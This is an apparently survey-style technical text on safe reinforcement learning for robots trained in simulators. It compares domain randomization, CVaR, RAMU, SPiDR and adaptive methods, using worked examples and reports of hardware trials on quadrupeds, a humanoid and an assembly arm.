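The algorithm pools episodes from all simulators, estimates a single average cost, and adjusts a single multiplier, so ordinary safe reinforcement learning software needs hardly any modification.

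### What the average permits

Suppose the designer of the fast-or-slow robot trains it in two equally likely simulators, with slip probabilities of 0.02 and 0.08 per fast step. With 40 fast steps, the expected cost is 0.8 in the first and 3.2 in the second. The average equals the budget of 2, so training produces the same plan as it would for a floor known to have a slip probability of 0.05. The policy meets its constraint on average, but its expected cost in the second simulator is 60% over budget.

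The average constraint cost over floors is the right measure for a company that runs hundreds of robots on floors like the simulated ones and cares only about the total number of slips. But a robot that works only on the slippery floor does not benefit from the low cost on the other floor.

Widening the range may not help either. If the slip probability varies between 0.04 and 0.06, or between 0 and 0.10, the average is still 0.05 and the plan still has 40 fast steps. In a similar experiment, As and colleagues widened the range of a simulated race car's throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but the car still exceeded its budget in a more realistic test simulator. All the ranges they tried have the same midpoint, which may partly explain why the extra variety did so little, though the average cost may have changed somewhat because the car's cost isn't simply proportional to the throttle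 parameter. Moving the range to 0.05–0.11 would make the fast-or-slow robot more careful, because the average would rise to 0.08 and the plan would have only 25 fast steps. Widening does help when cost rises steeply past some threshold, because the bad simulators then raise the average more than the good ones lower it.

*Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) argues that optimizing an average can be unacceptable when an agent must perform well even in environments that contribute little to that average. As with the rarely moved crates, a policy can incur very high costs in a few rare simulators and still meet a budget on average cost.

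### Stricter constraints

The designer could instead require J_C(π,p_ξ) ≤ d in every simulator, which is the constraint of a robust CMDP with the simulators as the uncertainty set. A compromise is to limit the average cost over the worst fraction of simulators, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR). *EPOpt* (2016) applied the same idea to reward, with no cost budget. It trained policies on the simulators in which they did worst, and learning became unstable if training started with only a small fraction of the simulators.

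The table shows what each constraint does to the fast-or-slow robot if every slip probability between 0.02 and 0.08 is equally likely.

| What must stay within the budget of 2 | Fast steps | Reward | Simulators over budget | Highest cost in any simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all simulators | 40 | 70 | 50% | 3.20 |
| Average over the worst half | 30.8 | 65.4 | 25% | 2.46 |
| Average over the worst fifth | 27.0 | 63.5 | 10% | 2.16 |
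| Cost in every simulator | 25 | 62.5 | 0% | 2.00 |

(For a fractional number of steps, the robot settles the last one by chance.)

In this example, reward is only one unit lower under the strictest constraint than under the limit on the worst fifth. That won't hold if the range includes a few very bad simulators. If there is even one simulator in which no policy can stay within the budget, no policy can satisfy the strictest constraint. The stricter constraints also need more data. An estimate for the worst fifth uses only a fifth of the episodes, and a budget for every simulator needs a separate cost estimate for each. A continuous range contains infinitely many simulators, so a designer can check only a sample.

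### Weighting the worse outcomes

Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, introduce a method called RAMU that needs only one simulator. Like the method with altered transitions in the last section, it changes recorded moves by a small percentage, but it draws the percentage at random (between −20% and +20%, separately for each number in the state) instead of training a network to choose it. The software creates five alternative next states for each move, estimates the future cost from each, sorts the five estimates from highest to lowest, and gives the i-th one the weight

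w_i = g(i/5) − g((i−1)/5), with g(u) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(u) + η)

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. The function g is the Wang transform, which comes from insurance pricing. For η = 0.75 the weights are about 46%, 23%, 15%, 10% and 6%, so future costs of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 count as 3.9 instead of their average of 3. For reward, the lowest estimate gets the largest weight. Setting η = 0 makes all the weights equal, and a different g would give CVaR.

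Queeney and Benosman prove that their constraint is equivalent to a limit on the average cost under the worst-case reweighting of the possible dynamics, where η determines how far the weights may shift. This is weaker than limiting the cost in each simulator. In the example with two floors, η = 0.75 raises the weight of the slippery floor from 50% to 77%. The robot then plans for a slip probability of 0.066 and takes 30 fast steps, which cost 2.4 on the slippery floor. The reweighting also happens separately at each step, so the worst-case dynamics can change from one step to the next, as in a rectangular uncertainty set.

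One study compared RAMU with domain randomization on the five simulated tasks that Queeney and colleagues used for their altered transitions. Each test varied one property of the robot, such as the length of the cart's pole. One version of domain randomization varied the same property during training, over the middle half of the test range. The other varied a different property, such as the pole's mass.

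| Training | Test cases within budget | Reward relative to ordinary training | Cost relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary constrained training | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Randomizing the property that changes in the test | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Randomizing a different property | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| RAMU with equal weights | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| RAMU with η = 0.75 | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |

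Randomization helped a great deal when the designer had guessed the right property and hardly at all otherwise. RAMU did slightly better without that guess. Most of its improvement came from simply altering the transitions, since weighting the altered transitions equally already raised the share of test cases within budget from 51% to 74%. This is probably because some altered transitions cross a threshold that the policy stays just under, which raises its estimated cost. Larger alterations kept more test cases within budget but lowered the reward.

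Planning for the worst alteration is even safer than planning for a weighted average. With Queeney and colleagues' learned alterations, 87% of test cases stayed within budget, compared with 80% for RAMU. The improvement was statistically significant, though reward was slightly lower.

### SPiDR: penalizing disagreement

SPiDR, As and colleagues' method, keeps domain randomization and its averaged constraint but changes the cost. Its name is short for "sim-to-real via pessimistic domain randomization". Training works as follows:

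1. Draw a batch of simulators at random and run the policy in each.
2. At every step, give the current state s and action a to n other randomly drawn simulators, and let each predict the next state.
3. Compute the variance of the n predictions for each number in the state, and add the variances up. The sum v(s,a) measures how much the simulators disagree.
4. Replace the cost of the step with c̃(s,a) = c(s,a) + κ·v(s,a), where κ ≥ 0 is a weight chosen by the designer. (As and colleagues write it as λ, but it isn't a Lagrange multiplier.)
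5. Continue the episode from the next state in the simulator that is running the policy. The n predictions serve only to compute the penalty.
6. Solve the resulting CMDP with any standard algorithm, using c̃ in place of c and the same budget d.

The policy can reduce the penalty by avoiding situations whose outcome depends on parameters the designer doesn't know. In a task where a cart has to swing up a pole, disagreement generally grew with the force applied to the cart and was highest when the pole was almost upright, where a small difference decides which way it falls. The penalty has an advantage over lowering the budget, which makes a policy avoid cost everywhere, including where the simulator is accurate.

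For the fast-or-slow robot, suppose κ·v is 0.03 for a fast step and zero for a slow one. A fast step then has an average cost of 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08, so a budget of 2 allows 25 fast steps. The robot stays within its budget on the slippery floor even though the constraint is still an average.

Randomness within each simulator also adds to the variance. If the state records whether the robot has slipped (1) or not (0), the variance of the prediction is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for the mixture of 2% and 8% floors. The variance is the same if every simulator gives a 5% chance of slipping, so the penalty discourages randomness even when the simulators agree. Many physics simulators are deterministic, which avoids the problem unless the designer adds random events.

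### When is the penalty large enough?

The safety theorem builds on As and colleagues' earlier lemma, which limits the real cost to the average simulated cost plus a term for the simulators' errors. If the penalty is at least as large as the error term, the penalized cost can't be less than the real cost, so a policy that keeps the penalized cost within d also keeps J_C(π,p\*) within d. It is sufficient that, for every state and action,

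κ·v(s,a) ≥ γ·L_C·max_ξ D_W(p_ξ,p\*)(s,a)

where D_W and L_C are the Wasserstein distance and the Lipschitz constant from that lemma. As and colleagues' own condition has an extra factor of 1/(1−γ) on the right. It is stricter than necessary, because the penalty already accumulates over all the steps of an episode.

In the earlier example, with L_C = 1 per metre, γ = 0.99 and an error of one centimetre per step, the penalty must be at least 0.0099 per step. If the simulators' predictions have a standard deviation of one centimetre, v is 0.0001 square metres and κ must be at least 99. If the standard deviation is two centimetres, a κ of 25 is enough. The right κ depends on the units, the task, how widely the simulators vary and the real error, which the designer doesn't know.

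The theorem is therefore conditional. It says that a large enough penalty makes the policy safe, but it can't say whether a given penalty is large enough. As and colleagues go some way towards closing this gap with a second result, which holds with high probability:

max_ξ D_W(p_ξ,p\*)(s,a) ≤ C₁·v(s,a) + C₂·ε + √(C₃/n) + C₄/n

The terms with n shrink as more simulators make predictions. The result assumes that the real dynamics and each simulator are within ε of the simulators' average in KL divergence, and more computation does not reduce ε. It also assumes that the predictions always have some minimum spread, in which case a large enough κ can cover the ε term as well.

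Like the KL balls discussed earlier, the assumption about KL divergence excludes any real event, such as a jam, that no simulator ever produces.

### Errors that all the simulators share

The two-action example from As and colleagues, described earlier for a single simulator, also applies to domain randomization. If every simulator has the same small error, training selects the unsafe action regardless of how the designer distributes the simulators.

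SPiDR can miss errors that all its simulators share, because simulators can agree and still be wrong. Suppose the designer varies the warehouse robot's load, but every simulator has a dry floor. While the robot cruises in a straight line, the load makes no difference, so the predictions are identical and v is zero. No value of κ adds a penalty there, even if the real robot would skid on a wet patch. When the robot brakes, a heavier load takes longer to stop, so the simulators disagree and the policy learns to brake early, which would also help on a wet floor. Varying one parameter can protect against errors in another, but only if both matter in the same situations.

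### Tests in changed simulators

As and colleagues tested this on six simulated tasks, training each method five times. Four tasks involve a cart with a pole, a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. In the other two, a robot drives to a goal among hazards and a race car avoids obstacles. On five tasks, the test changed at least one property that had been fixed in training. For example, the cart's motor strength varied in training but its pole length varied only in the test. The race car trained in simulators that ignored the forces between tyres and ground but was tested in one that included them.

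Policies trained in a single simulator or with plain domain randomization exceeded their budgets on all six tasks. SPiDR stayed within budget on all six, usually without losing much reward. RAMU did about as well on the four tasks with a pole or legs, but only SPiDR kept the race car within budget.

The tests were deliberately difficult for plain randomization, because the randomized properties always left out something that mattered. The results agree with Queeney and Benosman's result for randomizing the wrong property, but they don't show that randomization would fail if it covered the right ones. They are encouraging for SPiDR, since its penalty still worked on the race car even though all the simulators shared an error. The car's throttle varied between simulators, so fast driving probably made the simulators disagree more, and it probably also caused more trouble with the tyres.

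On three of the tasks, As and colleagues varied the number of predictions, n, from 1 to 128. A single prediction has no variance, so n = 1 is plain domain randomization. With n = 8 or more, the cost stayed within budget on all three tasks, and larger values had little effect on reward. Training took only slightly longer for n up to 32.

SPiDR also worked when the policy had to swing up the pole using only three small greyscale camera frames. The software computed the penalty from the simulator's exact positions and speeds. The cost stayed within budget in the test, and training took 33 minutes instead of 30. A policy can therefore learn the necessary caution without observing the quantities used to compute the penalty. The test changed the dynamics but not the appearance of the scene, so it gives no evidence about repainted crates or new lighting.

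### Choosing the size of the penalty

As and colleagues suggest measuring the typical size of v in simulation and starting with a κ that makes the penalty about as large as the highest cost of a single step. The designer then runs the policy on the real system and lowers κ until the real cost approaches the budget. If the initial κ is large enough, the first real run is safe, and later runs are needed only to increase reward.

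Tangri and Calliess followed a similar procedure when they compared SPiDR with their own method. Their tasks were a running robot with a speed limit, a robot that drives around hazards, and a grid with icy tiles. SPiDR stayed within budget on all three, but they had tuned κ separately for each target environment, which was also a simulation. They tried four or five values per task, ran each in three versions of the target environment, and chose among those with the fewest violations.

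| Task | Budget | κ suggested by the size of v | κ chosen after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot | 5 | 7 | 0.1 |
| Driving around hazards | 8 | 0.66 | 0.1 |
| Icy grid | 1.4 | 120 | 5 |

The chosen values are 7 to 70 times lower than the suggested ones, and the budget explains much of the difference. A penalty of about 1 per step adds up to about 100 over a long episode with γ = 0.99, but the running robot's whole budget is 5. A policy can therefore meet the penalized constraint only if it avoids nearly all disagreement. On the icy grid, Tangri and Calliess found that the suggested κ left no permitted policy. In that case, the training algorithm they used only reduces the penalized cost, without optimizing for reward.

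A designer who starts with a high value may therefore get a robot that does nothing useful, while starting low risks a violation in the first real run. Tangri and Calliess tuned using runs in the target environment, so their results don't show that SPiDR would have been safe and useful without target data. However, when As and colleagues varied the range of motor strengths in a pole-balancing task, κ = 0.6 kept the cost within budget for every range, with some loss of reward.

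Another option is to start with a cautious policy and improve it later. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) uses SPiDR to train initial policies for a method that keeps learning in the target environment.

### Choosing the ranges

A wide randomization range is more likely to include the real robot, but it also makes the problem harder. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) warns that very broad randomization can add scenarios that no policy can solve, and notes that choosing informative ranges still depends on the problem. Under an average cost budget, unavoidable costs in such scenarios also leave less of the budget for the others. If the fast-or-slow robot jams in 5% of the simulators at a cost of 40, whatever the policy does, those jams use up the whole average budget of 2, and the policy has to go slow all the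 time in the other 95%.

In SPiDR, the penalty also depends on the width of the randomization range. If the next state depends roughly linearly on a parameter, doubling that parameter's range quadruples the variance, so a κ that suited the old range may be far too high for the new one. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) notes that As and colleagues used very limited randomization when training on the task with hazards, and uses much wider ranges to train its own method.

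*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the real machine first and randomizing only what remains uncertain. If measurements narrow the slip probability from 0.02–0.08 to 0.04–0.06, a policy that must stay within budget in every simulator can take 33 fast steps instead of 25. It also recommends accounting for dependencies between parameters. For example, a heavy parcel on top of a robot raises the robot's centre of mass, so drawing parcel weight and centre of mass independently produces robots that can't exist, and the policy gives up reward to protect against them.

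The same text recommends testing policies on parameter settings, sensor conditions and delays held out of training. Tests of constraints should also vary properties that training kept fixed. Queeney and Benosman's two versions of domain randomization differed by 21 percentage points on such a test, a difference a designer could easily have missed by checking each policy only on the property it had trained with.

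## What happened when simulator-trained policies ran on real robots?

In all the transfer tests described so far, the experimenters chose how the test environment would differ from the training environment. On a real robot, many things differ at once, and nobody has a complete list of them. Only a few studies have measured constraint costs on hardware. In some, the cost rose well above its simulated level, and in one it stayed well within budget.

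### How hardware can raise a cost

Many robot policies don't command the motors directly. They choose a target angle for each joint, and a simple controller converts it into a torque:

τ = K_p·(q_target − q) − K_d·q̇

where q is the joint's angle, q̇ is its speed, and K_p and K_d are fixed gains. Anything that makes a joint lag behind its target therefore raises the torque, even if the policy chooses the same targets as in simulation. If a robot is 10% heavier than its model, its knees sag until the larger gap supplies roughly 10% more torque. A policy whose knee torque peaked at 95% of the limit in simulation would then exceed the limit. Errors of this size do occur. Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, found a mismatch of more than 8 kg between the official model of a Unitree H1 humanoid and the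 real robot, which is over 10% of its weight.

Other differences raise other costs (the numbers here are only illustrations):

- Ground friction. A car at 3 metres per second stops in 90 centimetres if it can brake at 5 metres per second squared, but needs about 113 if its tyres allow only 4. An obstacle one metre away is safe in the first case and not in the second.
- Motor limits. If a motor can't deliver the torque that the controller requests, a fast-moving leg overshoots its target and may hit the end of its range.
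- Delay. With an extra delay of 50 milliseconds, the same car travels another 15 centimetres before it starts to brake. In a walking robot, late corrections can also make the joints swing back and forth faster than they did in simulation.
- Sensor noise. Noisy joint readings make the policy's targets jump, and every jump produces a burst of torque.
- Contact. Suppose an arm presses with an extra 10 newtons for every millimetre between its target and its actual position. If a part sits 2 millimetres higher than the arm's sensors indicate, the contact force rises by 20 newtons.

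In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) randomized similar factors when they trained walking robots: observation noise, friction in the motors and on the ground, controller gains, the position and shape of the feet, and delay. But hardware doesn't always make violations more likely. Extra friction inside a joint raises the torque it needs but also slows it down, so the joint is less likely to break a speed limit.

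### SPiDR on a race car and a quadruped

On two robots, As and colleagues compared plain domain randomization with SPiDR, their version that adds a penalty for disagreement between simulators. They trained every policy entirely in simulation.

The first robot was a small remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal without hitting three obstacles. The safety penalty for each collision equaled the car's kinetic energy at that moment, so hitting an obstacle at twice the speed quadrupled the penalty. Each step outside the arena added a penalty of 1. A motion-capture system tracked the car, and the software estimated its speed from those measurements. Each policy had five trials from roughly the same starting point.

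The second was a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot about the size of a dog, which had to follow commands to walk forwards, sideways or in a turn. A time step had a cost of 1 if any joint went beyond 75% of its limit in either direction, because large joint movements can make the legs hit each other. Each policy had ten trials and received the same sequence of commands as the others.

Plain domain randomization met the constraint in simulation but violated it by a wide margin on both robots, while SPiDR met its constraint on both. The paper by As and colleagues plots the costs without listing the values, so the exact size of the violations is uncertain.

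On the car, plain domain randomization earned less reward than SPiDR because its faster policies often overshot the goal, so SPiDR's caution did not reduce its reward in this task. On the Go1, both methods lost about the same amount of reward in the move from simulation to reality, so they would have appeared to transfer equally well if only reward had been measured.

As and colleagues repeated the quadruped experiment with PPO instead of SAC as the learning algorithm, and with a Lagrange multiplier. Again, plain domain randomization satisfied the constraint only in simulation, while SPiDR also satisfied it on the robot. The original result is therefore less likely to have come from a quirk of SAC.

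As and colleagues also tested RAMU, which gives more weight to the worse outcomes of altered transitions. It followed the commands in 12 ± 4.8% of the quadruped trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed all of its trials without a fall. But they trained RAMU with its default settings in a single simulator, without domain randomization, and they note that one could combine RAMU with domain randomization. The trials therefore give little information about how RAMU handles cost, though they suggest that a walking policy may need some randomized training to stay upright.

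### Would a lower budget have been enough?

A simpler remedy is to keep plain domain randomization and train with a lower budget. As and colleagues tried this on the real car with training budgets of 7.5 and 0. The real cost fell but still exceeded the original budget. With a training budget of 0, the algorithm failed to find a policy that met the constraint even in simulation. The test therefore shows that this remedy is hard to apply with a standard algorithm, but it leaves open whether a policy that achieved zero cost in simulation would have been safe on the car.

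SPiDR also had an adjustable setting, the weight of its penalty. As and colleagues ran the car with weights of 45, 55, 60, 65 and 0, which is plain domain randomization. A weight of 45 kept the cost within budget and still let the car reach its goal. They followed the procedure described earlier, starting with a high weight and lowering it after runs on the real system. The policies never trained on real data, but the researchers used some to choose the weight that balanced safety and reward.

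### How much can so few trials show?

According to As and colleagues' project page, the real-world costs cover five training seeds, with several runs per seed. If every seed had the stated number of runs, each method was run about 25 times on the car and 50 times on the quadruped.

These runs are less informative than 75 runs in different conditions would be, because the car always started from about the same place and faced the same obstacles. Repeated runs of one policy therefore mostly measure small random variations. The effective sample for comparing the methods is closer to five trained policies each, on one car and one type of quadruped.

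These trials show that plain domain randomization can fail on hardware, since the violations were large and occurred on two very different machines. They are much weaker evidence that SPiDR is reliable. Even if ten independent runs all stay within budget, the chance of exceeding it in the next run could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. A rare crash at full speed could also account for most of the car's expected cost without appearing in any of the trials.

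The quadruped's constraint also served as an early warning, since it counted a joint at 80% of its limit as a violation even though that may do no harm. The trials show that the constraint's cost can exceed its budget after transfer, but not how often the robot would have damaged itself.

### A humanoid that broke its torque limits

Muraccioli and colleagues ran the same walking policy on a simulated and a real H1 humanoid for about a minute each and counted constraint violations across all joints.

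*CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method used to train the policy and demonstrated it on a small quadruped that climbed stairs and slopes. Whenever the robot violates a constraint during training, the method cuts off its future reward with some probability. This discourages violations without a multiplier or an explicit cost budget.

| Constraint | Included in training? | Violations per second, simulation | Violations per second, real robot |
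|---|---|---|---|
| Joint torque | Yes | 3.14 | 8.97 |
| Joint angle | Yes | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Collisions between body parts | Ankles only | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Joint speed | No | 0.00 | 1.05 |

Torque violations nearly tripled on the real robot, even though Muraccioli and colleagues had corrected most of the error in the robot's mass before training. They had commanded the robot to stand still, but it kept stepping and drifted. Faster walking might well have caused more violations.

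The policy never broke the speed limits in simulation, but the real robot broke them about once a second. Adding these limits to ordinary multiplier training might have changed nothing, because their multiplier would have fallen to zero in simulation.

A filter that corrected the walking policy's commands at run time reduced violations from 10.04 per second to 0.80, all of them in joint speed. These measurements come from one policy on one robot, and a minute of walking contains many similar steps, so the large number of violations doesn't make up for the lack of variety.

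### A quadruped that stayed within budget

Kim and colleagues got a more encouraging result with Raibo, a quadruped they took along a hiking route and around a campus. They trained a policy with eleven constraints, including limits on joint movement, body contact, foot slip and step timing. From about 25 minutes of outdoor sensor data, they calculated the real robot's constraint costs for three of these.

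| Constraint | Budget | Cost in simulation | Cost on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint angle | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| Joint speed | 0.025 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Joint torque | 0.025 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

(A cost of 0.025 means that the joints are outside their permitted range 2.5% of the time, averaged over all joints.)

The torque cost doubled, much as it rose on the H1, but it started at 4% of the budget and so stayed well within it. The other two costs fell. The two columns are not strictly comparable because the simulated terrain differed from the outdoor routes.

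Kim and colleagues first trained a "teacher" policy under the constraints, using information a real robot can't measure, such as ground friction. They then trained a "student" policy, without constraints, to imitate the teacher from ordinary sensor readings, and ran the student outdoors. Imperfect imitation could have led the student to violate constraints that the teacher satisfied, but it stayed within these three limits.

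The training method probably helped to leave a margin. For each constraint, it adds log(d − J_C)/t to the objective, where t is a fixed number that sets how steep the penalty is. This term falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the budget, so training pushes the policy to stay some distance below it. A multiplier applies no such pressure until the cost reaches the budget. When Kim and colleagues trained in simulation with P3O, a method that penalizes cost only above the budget, the joint-angle cost ended exactly at the limit of 0.025, so any increase on the real robot would have violated the constraint.

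Kim and colleagues also set generous budgets. Raibo has 12 joints and its policy acts 100 times a second, so the three real-world costs correspond to about 12 violations per second if every joint is counted at every policy step. That is slightly more than the H1's 10.04, which Muraccioli and colleagues treated as a serious problem. The comparison is rough because the limits differ and the two teams may have counted at different rates. Still, whether a robot "satisfied its constraints" depends on how many violations its designers chose to tolerate.

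### Contact force in gear assembly

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested a force constraint in *PPO-EAL*. A robot arm had to place a gear on a shaft and turn it until its teeth meshed with the neighbouring gears. In training, the contact force was allowed to exceed 15 newtons in at most 0.2% of steps. The training algorithm combines a Lagrange multiplier with a penalty on the square of the overshoot, and a second version also adjusts the multiplier based on how fast the cost is changing. To prepare for transfer, Ding and colleagues randomized the shaft's position, the controller gains and the errors in the position readings.

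In 20 tests on the real arm, the constrained policy succeeded 80% of the time and an ordinary PPO policy 30%. In the successful tests, the average peak force was 53.4 newtons for ordinary PPO, 28.7 for the constrained policy and 21.5 for the second version. Constrained training therefore still had a clear benefit on the real arm. It also didn't seem to make the robot worse at its task, perhaps because pressing too hard jams the gear.

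However, all three averages are above 15 newtons. The constrained policies may still have stayed within their budget, which allows brief peaks, but 0.2% of an 11-second assembly is only about 0.02 seconds, and any longer peak would have exceeded it. Ding and colleagues don't report how long the force stayed above the threshold on the real arm, or how high it peaked in simulation, so we can compare the methods with each other but can't tell how much the cost rose in the transfer.

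The force figures also exclude the failed tests, which may include the hardest impacts. About 14 of 20 tests failed with ordinary PPO, and 4 of 20 failed with the first constrained version.

When Ding and colleagues moved the shaft outside the area used in training, ordinary PPO failed all 20 tests, while the constrained policy succeeded in about 80%. They reported no forces for these tests in the paper, so the results are evidence about task success under a shift but not about whether the policies satisfied the constraint.

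### Transfers reported without violation rates

Larger hardware studies exist, such as *IndustReal* (2023), an earlier system for robotic assembly that reports success rates of 83–99% over 600 real trials. That is 30 times as many trials as in one of Ding and colleagues' comparisons, and strong evidence that assembly skills can transfer. But a success rate alone can't show whether a robot kept within a cost budget, because a trial in which the robot forces a part into place still counts as a success.

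Even papers about constraints sometimes report violations only in simulation. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) trains a Unitree G1 humanoid with limits on joint acceleration and on how quickly the policy's commands change. In simulation, at least one upper-body joint exceeded its acceleration limit in 0.10% of steps, and at least one lower-body joint did so in 0.16%. For the real robot, the paper gives averages over three runs instead of violation rates. The average upper-body acceleration was 1.75 radians per second squared, compared with 3.82 for a policy trained with smoothness rewards.

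The real robot moved more smoothly, and it also shook less on carpet, grass, gravel and slopes. But an average can be low even if accelerations occasionally go far above the limit, which the constraint was meant to prevent. The experimenters recorded the joint movements, so they could probably have calculated the violation rate too.

In *Gameplay Filters*, Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2025) trained a safety filter in simulation against an adversary that imitates worst-case events and simulator errors. They then tested it on two types of quadruped while people tugged at the robots or made them walk on terrain that the simulator didn't include. The filter worked better than the alternatives under these disturbances. This is useful evidence about preventing falls, but because the filter overrides unsafe actions, the test doesn't show whether a policy would stay within a cost budget by itself.

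### Why are failures seldom published?

Some constraints are hard to check outside a simulator. Kim and colleagues could check only three of their eleven because the robot's sensors didn't directly measure the others, which included contact between the body and the ground. As and colleagues chose to constrain the Go1's joint angles partly because the robot measures them accurately. Published hardware results therefore often cover constraints that are easy to measure, which may not be the ones that matter most for safety.

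Experimenters also avoid running the policies most likely to fail on real robots. Muraccioli and colleagues tested fast walking only in simulation, citing the risk to the hardware as one reason. Under the unfiltered policy, the simulated H1 broke a joint limit in 84% of runs and collided with itself in the other 16%, typically within three seconds. The policy might have done better or worse on a real H1.

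Dangerous runs usually end early. Muraccioli and colleagues started a Kinova arm from a position that its policy hadn't trained with, and the arm exceeded a joint limit and shut itself down. The policy had trained without constraints, so no constraint failed to transfer. When the G1 held a 1.2 kg load in its hand, an operator had to step in to keep a comparison policy from becoming unstable. Stopping the robot is the right decision, but it also stops the constraint cost from accumulating. If the experimenters then average over only the steps before the stop, or over only the successful runs, the policy looks safer than it was.

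Which trials get published probably affects this evidence too. The clearest hardware violations in this section, by plain domain randomization in the SPiDR trials and by the unfiltered policy on the H1, come from comparison policies in papers that propose a remedy. Teams whose policies exceeded their budgets but who found no remedy have less to publish, and teams whose ordinary policies stayed within budget have little reason to write about the problem. Published results could therefore make violations look either rarer or more common than they are, and we can't tell which without a count of the unpublished trials.

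## Can a policy adapt after deployment without exceeding its budget?

Most of the experiments so far froze the policy before the test. A frozen policy has to be cautious about every condition it might meet, so a robot prepared for slippery floors stays just as cautious after a week on a dry one. A policy that kept learning could drop the unnecessary caution, or correct behavior that violates a constraint. But a robot learns how risky an action is mostly by taking it, so the learning itself can cause violations.

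The fast-or-slow robot needs about 700 fast steps to tell a floor with a slip probability of 5% from one with 8%, with a 5% chance of either mistake. At 40 fast steps per episode, this takes 18 episodes, but the expected cost per episode on the 8% floor is 3.2, which exceeds the budget of 2. At 25 fast steps per episode, the robot stays within budget on both floors but needs 29 episodes. If it takes only slow steps, it learns nothing about the floor because it never slips.

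### Inferring the hidden parameters

One approach is to train a policy that takes a description of its environment as an extra input, and to estimate that description after deployment. In *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026), Han and Feng train the policy in many randomized simulators together with an encoder, a network that turns recorded transitions into a short list of numbers, z, representing whatever matters about the environment, such as its friction. After deployment the networks stay fixed, and the encoder updates its estimate ẑ as new transitions come in.

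They bound the real cost in three steps. Let z\* be the description the encoder would produce with unlimited real data, and let J(z) be the policy's expected cost in the real environment when its input is z.

1. With the right description, the policy keeps its budget: J(z\*) ≤ d.
2. An error in the description changes the cost at most in proportion: |J(ẑ) − J(z\*)| ≤ L·‖ẑ − z\*‖, where L is a Lipschitz constant.
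3. Therefore J(ẑ) ≤ d + L·‖ẑ − z\*‖.

Averaging over the data that produced ẑ gives

J_C(π,p\*) ≤ d + L·ε(N)

where ε(N) is the average error of the estimate after N real transitions.

Suppose the fast-or-slow robot estimates the slip probability as q and plans 2/q fast steps. On a floor where the true probability is 8%, its expected cost is 0.16/q, which equals 2 when the estimate is correct. For estimates of 5% or more, the expected cost changes by at most 0.64 for each percentage point of change in the estimate. An estimate of 7% is one point too low, so the expected cost is at most 2.64, and its exact value is about 2.29.

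The first two steps are Han and Feng's assumptions that the real environment lies within the randomized range and that the policy stays within its budget everywhere in that range. But they train with an ordinary multiplier, which controls only the average cost across simulators. Suppose half the simulators have a floor with a slip probability of 1%, half have one with 8%, and the robot knows which floor it is on. The most rewarding plan with an average cost of 2 goes fast all the time on the 1% floor, at a cost of 1, and takes 37.5 fast steps on the 8% floor, at a cost of 3. The robot therefore exceeds its budget of 2 on the 8% floor, even though its description of the floor is perfect.

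The bound is also weakest at the start, when the robot has no data. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Pre-Adaptation of Meta Reinforcement Learning* that many adaptive methods ignore the safety of the policy when it first encounters a new task. Han and Feng deal with this by making the robot more cautious at first. Their cost network predicts a range of possible future costs instead of a single average. Early on, the software judges each action by the worse part of that range and shifts the action towards a safer one if the predicted cost is over budget. As the robot collects data, the software includes more of the range and corrects less.

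A sufficient level of caution provably exists once the robot has collected enough data, but the proof doesn't cover the first steps. For those steps, the level is calibrated in simulation, using median values for simplicity. Half of the simulated environments exceed the median, so this choice isn't very conservative.

They tested the method on a simulated robot that drives to goals among hazards, with a cost budget of 10.

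| Method | Cost in new environments | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 35.9 | 83.2 |
| SPiDR | 11.2 | 43.4 |
| Encoder without extra caution | 10.1 | 54.2 |
| Encoder with extra caution | 8.9 | 49.6 |

Without the extra caution, the cost started above the budget and fell as the estimate improved, as the bound suggests. With it, the cost stayed within budget throughout. Some test conditions were outside the training range (the robot's mass was up to twice normal, compared with 1.5 times in training), so the method can work even where the proof doesn't apply.

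But it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from knowing the environment. In training, the encoder policy earned a reward of 35 and the domain-randomized policy earned 61, at about the same cost. A policy with more information should be able to earn at least as much, so the encoder policy may just have learned to drive more cautiously.

### Exploring from a cautious policy

SOOPER, which Wendl, As and colleagues introduce in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), limits the cost of learning more directly. It starts with a cautious "prior" policy and trains a second policy to explore. Before each exploratory action, the software computes

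Φ = C_t + γ^t·Q(s_t,a_t)

where C_t is the discounted cost so far in the episode and Q is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the prior policy to the end. If Φ is below the budget d, the robot takes the action. Otherwise the prior policy chooses the action.

The robot therefore takes a risk only if it could then return to the prior policy without exceeding its budget. Suppose the fast-or-slow robot's prior policy always goes slow, and the pessimistic slip probability is 8%. After one slip, another fast step gives Φ = 1.08, which is under the budget of 2. After two slips, it gives 2.08, so the robot goes slow. The robot that counts its slips behaves the same way. If the prior policy instead takes 25 fast steps, its pessimistic cost is already 2, so the second policy cannot explore at the start of an episode.

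To estimate Q, SOOPER learns several models of the dynamics from all the real data collected so far and adds a penalty to the cost wherever their predictions differ, much as SPiDR does with its simulators. More data reduce these differences, so SOOPER has to use the prior policy less often.

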